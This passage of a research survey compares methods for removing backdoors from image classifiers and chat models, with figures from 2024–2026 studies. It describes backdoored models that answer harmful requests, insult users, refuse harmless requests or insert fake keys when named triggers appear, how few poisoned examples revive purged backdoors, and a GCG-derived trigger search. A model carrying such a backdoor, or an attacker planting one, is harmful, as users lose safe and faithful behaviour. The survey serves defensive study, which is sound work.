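PAM works less well on the other datasets. The researchers state that its average ASR after retuning is below 4.5% on all three, but they report an average of 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, where the ASR for SSBA is 14.3%. Clean accuracy there fell from 73.1% to 68.2%. The researchers also set ρ separately for different attacks on CIFAR-10, which a user who doesn't know the attack can't do. Against Blended, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the ASR after retuning from 33.3% to 2.7% and lowered accuracy before retuning by 0.7 points. They suggest choosing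 ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a threshold.

### A 2026 re-test with ten attacks

PAM did much worse when *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the retuning test on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks. Several plant triggers that share features with ordinary images. The table gives averages over all ten. Before any defense, ASR was 97.0% and clean accuracy was 90.3%.

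| Defense | Clean accuracy | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Real triggers with correct labels | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute PAM's failures to BTI-DBF, which can't reconstruct triggers that are entangled with normal image content. ANP looks better here than in the 2024 study, partly because some of the backdoors it removed didn't return. BadNets' attack success rate recovered to only 3.6%, compared with 100% in the earlier study's ResNet-18 models. It isn't clear why, but removal results elsewhere have varied just as much with how the attacker trained the model.

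Even in the correct-label control, Refool, an attack whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass, returned to a 70.8% success rate. Another attack returned to 26.1%, and the other eight averaged 0.4%. The comparison doesn't include a model that was never poisoned, so part of the 70.8% could come from a trigger that any model learns quickly.

BI-BAU is the group's own method and needs only clean images. For each image, it computes a perturbation that resembles the backdoor's features but preserves the picture's content, then trains the model to give the correct label despite it. It came close to the control but lowered accuracy by about six points. When attackers deliberately made triggered images resemble the target class, the attack success rate after retuning stayed below 9%, but accuracy fell by 17.6 points.

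### Who would retrain a purified model

An attacker rarely gets to retrain a user's model, and one who could would hardly need the old backdoor, since they could plant a new one. The 2024 researchers accept that retuning is unrealistic as an attack and use it mainly to measure what remains of a backdoor after a defense. They also revived backdoors in purified models without retraining the models.

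Users, however, keep tuning their models as new data arrive, and an attacker can contribute to those data. The label-consistent attack needed only two triggered images in the retuning set. Zeng and colleagues' inspectors missed such images about 86% of the time. If a user missed them at the same rate and each miss were independent, both images would go unnoticed about 74% of the time (0.86² ≈ 0.74).

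Later tuning might revive lost behaviour even without triggered data. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) trained language models to forget hazardous biological and cyber knowledge, and some of it came back after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems and news classification. A backdoor may behave differently from knowledge, though. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), simple triggers in two small language models faded almost completely after clean tuning, but an attack designed to align with the user's gradients persisted nearly intact. For a simple trigger, then, the danger in later tuning comes mostly from contaminated data.

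### Relearning tests on language models

There are few direct tests of relearning in models that generate text. Yang and colleagues purified LLaVA-1.5-7B against two backdoors, then continued fine-tuning it on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. After fine-pruning or the data-free pruning method, 50 examples restored a high attack success rate, about a sixth of the roughly 300 the attacker had originally used. The rate rose much more slowly after their own method. However, they report no never-poisoned model for comparison, and the retraining changed only the adapter.

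Kim and colleagues describe the closest equivalent of the correct-label control for text, which is to insert a known trigger into ordinary prompts and train the model on the normal responses. They compared removal methods by ASR, change in ordinary outputs, capability and safety, but not by resistance to relearning.

Research on making language models forget knowledge suggests that knowing the target may not always be enough. In that work the defender has the very texts the model should forget, yet the model still relearns the knowledge with little training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues theoretically that training to forget mostly changes the directions in which the model's internal representations of those texts vary most, and that retraining on similar texts recovers these directions first. Changes along directions with less variation should be much harder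 to reverse. The argument uses a simplified, linear model of training and concerns facts, not triggers.

Zhao and colleagues measured PURE's label flip rate after its second fine-tuning but didn't then fine-tune the models on triggered reviews. The trigger "cf" still has the embedding the attacker trained, so a few triggered reviews in the user's next batch of data might be enough to reconnect it to the positive label, unless only the heads that PURE switched off could use that embedding.

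## Pruning and clean fine-tuning in generative language models

PURE, fine-pruning and most of the other defenses covered so far began as methods for classifiers, but many of the models people download today generate text. In 2026, several groups tested the same ideas on chat models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on ordinary clean examples, the backdoors still worked on about two thirds of triggered prompts on average. Pruning attention heads badly damaged the models without removing the backdoors. Newer methods did much better, but each uses something a clean dataset does not contain, such as a guess at the attacker's aim or the trigger itself.

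### No label, no CLS token and no single accuracy

A backdoor in a model that writes text can produce any kind of output. In the 2026 tests, backdoors made models insult the user, refuse harmless requests, insert a secret key into a program, or answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse. This last kind, called a jailbreak backdoor, was the most common.

Because the output is free text, researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if the reply to a triggered harmful request lacks the usual wording of a refusal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) requires one classifier to judge the reply unsafe and another to confirm that it carries out the request. If a defense leaves a model that writes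 nonsense, its replies count as successful attacks under the first rule and as evidence of a successful defense under the second.

Even without a trigger, the backdoored models that Iwahana and colleagues tested answered between 2% and 23% of harmful requests, so a defense can lower the ASR to about that level without changing the model's ordinary safety.

PURE doesn't transfer directly to these models because, like the Llama-2 model that Jin and colleagues tested, they have no CLS token. They also have no single accuracy score to compare with the 85% limit, so researchers use several benchmarks instead. Two common ones are MT-Bench, in which another model grades replies to conversational questions out of ten, and HumanEval, which measures the share of programming problems a model solves.

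Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Plato's Form* that fine-tuning, fine-pruning and PURE all assume clean data from the task the model will perform. Someone who downloads a general-purpose chat model may not know what that task will be, which makes the clean set harder to define.

### Clean fine-tuning as a baseline

Kim and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors. They planted six backdoors each in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, combining three behaviours (an insult, a stock refusal and a fake API key in code) with two triggers. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset. The mean attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 69.3% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 65.4% on Qwen.

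The standard deviations across the six attacks were 42 and 45 points, so fine-tuning nearly removed some backdoors and hardly affected others. Benchmark scores rose slightly on both models, so a user could not tell from them that backdoors remained.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, ran a similar control with much more text. They planted eight backdoors in Llama and Qwen models and continued training on clean educational web pages for 20 steps of 1,024 sequences, or up to about 84 million tokens. The backdoors' ASR did not change. But 20 steps is a short run, and Souly and colleagues brought the ASR of a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct close to zero with 100,000 clean examples. A large amount of clean text can therefore leave a backdoor intact if the model takes few steps on it, though longer training might still remove it.

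Fine-tuning on refusals is a more targeted baseline. Iwahana and colleagues planted jailbreak backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then fine-tuned the model for five passes over harmful requests paired with refusals. As a pruning baseline, they zeroed the half of the LoRA parameters with the smallest absolute values.

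| Trigger | ASR before | After refusal fine-tuning | After pruning | Without a trigger, before any defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 74.8% | 5.1% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 2.0% |
| Question structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 70.7% | 3.0% |

Each figure comes from one run on 99 requests, so differences of a few points mean little. The style backdoor survived almost intact, whereas plain fine-tuning seems to have removed most of it in the BERT tests. One reason may be that ordinary film reviews vary in style, while training a model to refuse harmful requests written in modern English does not teach it to respond differently to Shakespearean prose.

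The pruning baseline changed only about 0.15% of the model's parameters, and it removed the smallest ones, which probably matter least to the backdoor too. It provides little evidence about pruning methods designed to find the backdoor.

### Head pruning on chat models

Li and colleagues compared their own method, DeCNIP, with baselines that included PURE and the gradient rule of Chapagain and colleagues. They tested five chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B) with four jailbreak attacks, which used the triggers "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI", "Current year: 2024" and "cf". Two of the attacks edit the model's weights directly instead of training on poisoned data. The table gives averages over all twenty combinations of model and attack, with DeCNIP in the last row.

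| Defense | ASR | MT-Bench (out of 10) | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 7.6 | 52.4% |
| Weight pruning | 29.9% | 6.0 | 26.8% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 22.6% | 6.7 | 31.8% |
| PURE | 31.8% | 3.8 | 10.8% |
| Gradient head pruning | 31.1% | 3.8 | 15.6% |
| DeCNIP | 2.5% | 7.3 | 50.8% |

PURE halved the ASR, but it also halved the MT-Bench score and cut the models' coding ability by four fifths. After PURE, Llama-3.1 had an ASR of 58.9% and a HumanEval score of 0.6%. The ASR may have fallen partly because the models could no longer write usable answers to harmful requests, since the classifier rule counts a useless answer as a failed attack.

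These results are a weak test of whether head pruning can work in principle. Li and colleagues rebuilt the training data for PURE from harmful requests and otherwise kept its default settings. They don't explain what they used in place of the CLS token or the accuracy limit. A version designed for chat models might do less damage.

Safety fine-tuning on a public set of safety examples had different results across model families, which the average does not show. It left an ASR of about 53% on both Llama models but only 1% to 3% on Gemma and the two Qwen models. The low ASR on Qwen2.5 is misleading because the model's HumanEval score fell from 74.8% to 0.4%. On Gemma, the fine-tuning worked with little loss of performance, though the backdoors started with an ASR of only 30%.

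The paper also reports scores for everyday dialogue, but they are not good evidence that PURE preserved the models. Although PURE appears to barely lower these scores, in 12 of the 20 rows its score is identical to that of another defense, quantization, which looks like a copying error.

### DeCNIP and the search for trigger-like tokens

DeCNIP searches for strings that behave like a trigger and then weakens the neurons that respond to them. Li and colleagues based it on two observations about backdoored chat models. First, different strings can set off the same backdoor. In one Llama-2 model, the full trigger "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 66% of harmful requests and "OpenAI" alone on 64%. Second, in the later layers, the model's internal activity on a harmful request with the trigger is closer to its activity on a harmless request than to its activity on the same harmful request without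 the trigger.

The user needs 50 harmful requests, 100 ordinary ones and a classifier that recognises harmful replies. The method then works as follows:

1. Start with the string "!!!" in front of the harmful requests.
2. Use gradients to find replacement tokens that make the model's output on those requests more like its output on ordinary requests.
3. Try a batch of random replacements from this list, keep the best one, and repeat.
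4. Save every string that makes the model answer enough of the harmful requests.
5. Compare each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with the saved strings against its average on harmful and ordinary requests without them.
6. Multiply the weights of the neurons that differ most by 0.1.

In step 5, the method selects a neuron if its activation rises by more than a fixed amount and by more than a fixed proportion, which are 1 and 25% for Llama-2. A neuron whose activation goes from 2 to 3.5 qualifies, because the rise is 1.5, or 75%. A neuron that goes from 6 to 7.2 passes the first threshold but does not qualify, because the rise is only 20%. In some parts of the network, a neuron also qualifies if its activation changes sign by a large enough margin.

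The selected neurons made up between 0.04% and 0.13% of each model. The search found mostly gibberish strings, such as "DEV grpcCONS", but weakening the neurons that responded to them also reduced the average ASR of the real triggers from 65.2% to 2.5%. On Llama-2, two of the four attacks still worked on about 16% of requests. In a further test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, the average ASR fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

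The search and the cut-off both need more than a clean dataset. The search in steps 2 and 3 needs harmful requests, which means guessing that the backdoor is a jailbreak. Such requests are publicly available, so a user can easily act on that guess, but the search would not target a backdoor that inserts an insult or a fake key. The cut-off in step 4 is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues kept a string if its success rate was at least 90% of the real trigger's, which a user who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate. A fixed cut-off might work as well, but they didn't test one.

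The strings the search finds also may not be stand-ins for the trigger. DeCNIP adapts its search from GCG, a jailbreaking method that finds strings that make models answer harmful requests even when nobody has planted a backdoor. In a model with two backdoors, Iwahana and colleagues found that a GCG string changed the model's activity differently from either trigger, even when all three produced similar replies, though they had only 16 suitable examples. DeCNIP's success on the real triggers suggests that its strings share at least some neurons with the backdoor. Running the search on a never-poisoned model would show how many such strings it finds when there is no backdoor.

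The attackers and the defender also drew on the same public set of 100 harmful requests. Li and colleagues don't say whether the two selections overlapped. Xu and colleagues found that such overlap can make a defense look more effective than it is, although DeCNIP's final tests used 712 requests from other sources.

"Pruning" is a slightly misleading name for step 6, because removing the selected neurons completely would ruin the model. The table shows how the weight multiplier affected two models under one of the attacks.

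| Multiplier | Llama-3.1: ASR | Llama-3.1: HumanEval | Qwen3: ASR | Qwen3: HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 47.9% | 4.7% | 79.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 48.5% | 41.7% | 79.5% |
| 0.5 | 15.3% | 48.8% | 68.5% | 80.2% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 86.5% | 48.9% | 78.5% | 81.0% |

The neurons that carry the backdoor also matter for ordinary work. On Qwen3, the useful range of multipliers is narrow. A user who chose 0.25 instead of 0.1 would see almost the same coding score, but the backdoor would work on 42% of requests instead of 5%. A sensible rule would be to use the smallest multiplier that preserves benchmark scores, which gives 0.1 here and requires no knowledge of the trigger.

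### Planting a known backdoor and removing it

Iwahana and colleagues use their own backdoor in chat models as a stand-in for the unknown one, and they offer an explanation. Huang and colleagues did something similar with tool-using models.

The user first trains the downloaded model to answer harmful requests that contain a known trigger, "BadMagic". The training data for this stage are 200 such requests with harmful answers, mixed with 200 harmful requests that the model should refuse. The user then trains the model to refuse 200 requests containing "BadMagic". The two stages together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

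On Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the method lowered the unknown backdoor's attack success rate from 55–93% to 0–7%. The unknown triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean style and a question structure, all of which looked nothing like "BadMagic". Fine-tuning on refusals without the planted trigger had left the same Llama backdoors working on 24% to 88% of requests.

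The likely reason is that different triggers lead to the same behaviour by similar routes. For each trigger, the researchers measured how much it changed the model's internal activity on average:

TAC = average over prompts of (activity with the trigger − activity without it).

They then measured the cosine similarity between the changes for pairs of triggers. In the middle and later layers, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Similar replies might explain part of this, so the researchers also checked requests where two triggers produced very different replies, and the similarity remained high. Only 4 of the 99 requests met that condition, so they treat the check as supporting evidence.

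MT-Bench scores stayed level or rose slightly on Llama and Qwen and fell from around 4.6 to 4.1 on Mistral. A test on school mathematics makes it unlikely that the low ASR on harmful requests came from models refusing everything. Llama answered 2% of problems correctly when they contained a trigger designed to cause mistakes. After the researchers had planted and removed their own backdoor of the same kind, it answered 70.5% correctly, close to its 72% without a trigger.

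The method depends on knowing the attacker's aim. When the planted backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one was a jailbreak, the jailbreak's attack success rate after removal was still 62% on Llama, 48% on Qwen and 84% on Mistral. Iwahana and colleagues suggest that a user could plant several backdoors with different aims, but they don't test this. They also don't test an attacker who knows the method and trains a backdoor to use a different route.

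### Unlearning that carries over to other triggers

Bouger and colleagues asked how much removing one backdoor also removes others with different effects. Each of their eight triggers was a sequence of three unusual words. Two triggers switched the model's language to French or German, two changed the tone, two changed the text to capitals or lower case, and two made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

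To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained for 20 steps on web text in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger, followed by the normal continuation. A control run on the same text without these samples had no effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed the case. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged. The researchers report no substantial loss on general benchmarks.

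The two fixed-sentence backdoors were much harder to remove indirectly, and still worked almost every time after the researchers removed any of the other kinds. If the model had learned to ignore any odd group of three words, these two should have vanished too, because all eight triggers had that form. Whether removing one backdoor also removes another seems to depend more on what the backdoors do than on how their triggers look. The model may need a separate mechanism to output a fixed sentence.

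To test this, the researchers measured how much each removal changed the activity of each attention head and feed-forward block on texts containing a given trigger. The distance between two removals A and B is

D = Σ_c |d_A(c) − d_B(c)|,

where d_A(c) is the average change that removal A makes in component c. If the changes in three components are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 for one removal and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 for the other, the distance is 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. When removal A came close to the change that removing B's backdoor directly would make, that backdoor usually disappeared as well. The rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR averaged between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models.

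This distance explains the transfer, but a user can't calculate it for an unknown backdoor without first removing that backdoor. The user would have to plant several backdoors, remove them and hope that one was close enough to the unknown one. The experiment that comes closest to a real test used the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted the French and German triggers during pretraining. The researchers added six backdoors of their own to the 8-billion-parameter version. When they removed the one that switched text to lower case, the two older backdoors weakened, although those came from a much earlier stage of training.

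### Simulated backdoors and the original model

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, use planted backdoors to find the parts of the network to suppress. According to Kim's group and Iwahana's group, the user makes several backdoored variants of the downloaded model, looks for parameters that change consistently across them, suppresses those parameters and then fine-tunes the model. The user needs neither the trigger nor a trusted copy of the model.

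When Kim and colleagues re-tested the method on their six attacks, it left a mean ASR of 37.6% on Gemma and 27.8% on Qwen. It was more effective than clean fine-tuning but still unreliable, with standard deviations of 35 and 29 points. Benchmark scores rose by 1.6% on Gemma and 3.9% on Qwen, but harmful replies also became more common, by 6.5 and 1.4 points. The method also altered the models' ordinary output more than any other defense in the comparison.

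ProtoPurify, proposed by Chen and colleagues, also relies on simulated attacks but needs the clean base model that the attacker started from. The defender trains pairs of models on the same data, one with a backdoor and one without, and takes the difference between their weights. Averaging these differences over many simulated attacks gives a set of typical backdoor changes. The defender picks the one most similar to the suspect model's change from the base, then shrinks the matching part of the suspect model's change.

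Chen and colleagues report that this method brought the attack success rate below 10% and reduced ordinary performance by less than 3%. The base model is often easy to obtain if the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one such as Llama 3. The method doesn't help when the public model itself contains the backdoor, because the backdoor then doesn't show up in the difference between the two models.

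### Editing a backdoor direction out of the weights

NEEDLE, by Kim and colleagues, requires more knowledge than any of the other methods here, because the user must have the trigger and know where in the prompt it goes, but it needs no training. At each layer, the user averages the change in activity that the trigger causes, then slightly adjusts this average and rescales it to length 1 to get a backdoor direction b. The user then edits the weight matrices W of the middle and later layers so that their outputs have no component along b.

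Deleting the direction outright makes the model less safe, because b overlaps with the directions the model uses when it refuses harmful requests. In a test on Gemma, outright deletion raised the share of harmful replies by 14 points. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix R, and protects them:

u = b − RRᵀb, and W_new = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖².

The vector u is the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions. For example, if the only refusal direction is (1, 0), b is (0.6, 0.8), and a column of W is (1, 2), then u is (0, 0.8) and the new column is (1, −0.75). The new column's dot product with b is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so it no longer writes along the backdoor direction, and its refusal component is still 1. Deleting b outright would have changed that component from 1 to −0.32. A further correction adjusts each layer for the edits made to earlier ones. With both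 steps, harmful replies rose by 5.8 points in the same test.

Across the six attacks, NEEDLE cut the mean ASR from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen, and lowered benchmark scores by 0.5% and 0.7% respectively. It did worst when the backdoor's behaviour was itself a refusal, leaving ASRs of 11.5% and 15.5% on Qwen. In that case, the direction NEEDLE has to delete largely coincides with the directions it has to protect.

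Kim and colleagues also trained the models to give normal answers to ordinary prompts containing the trigger. This cut the ASR of the refusal backdoors to 0.5%, lower than with NEEDLE in all but one case, though it raised the share of harmful replies by 12 to 19 points. It also removed the insult backdoors almost completely. But the backdoors that inserted a fake key into code still had an ASR of 84% to 92%.

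The choice of clean prompts probably explains this failure. The fake-key backdoor acts only when the prompt contains the trigger and asks for code, and the attacker trained the model to answer other triggered prompts normally. Fine-tuning on Alpaca's general instructions with the trigger inserted therefore had very little to correct. NEEDLE removed both fake-key backdoors completely on each model, but it had estimated their direction from coding prompts. The comparison would have been fairer if the fine-tuning had used coding prompts too. Even a user who knows the trigger needs clean examples of the kind of request on which the backdoor acts.
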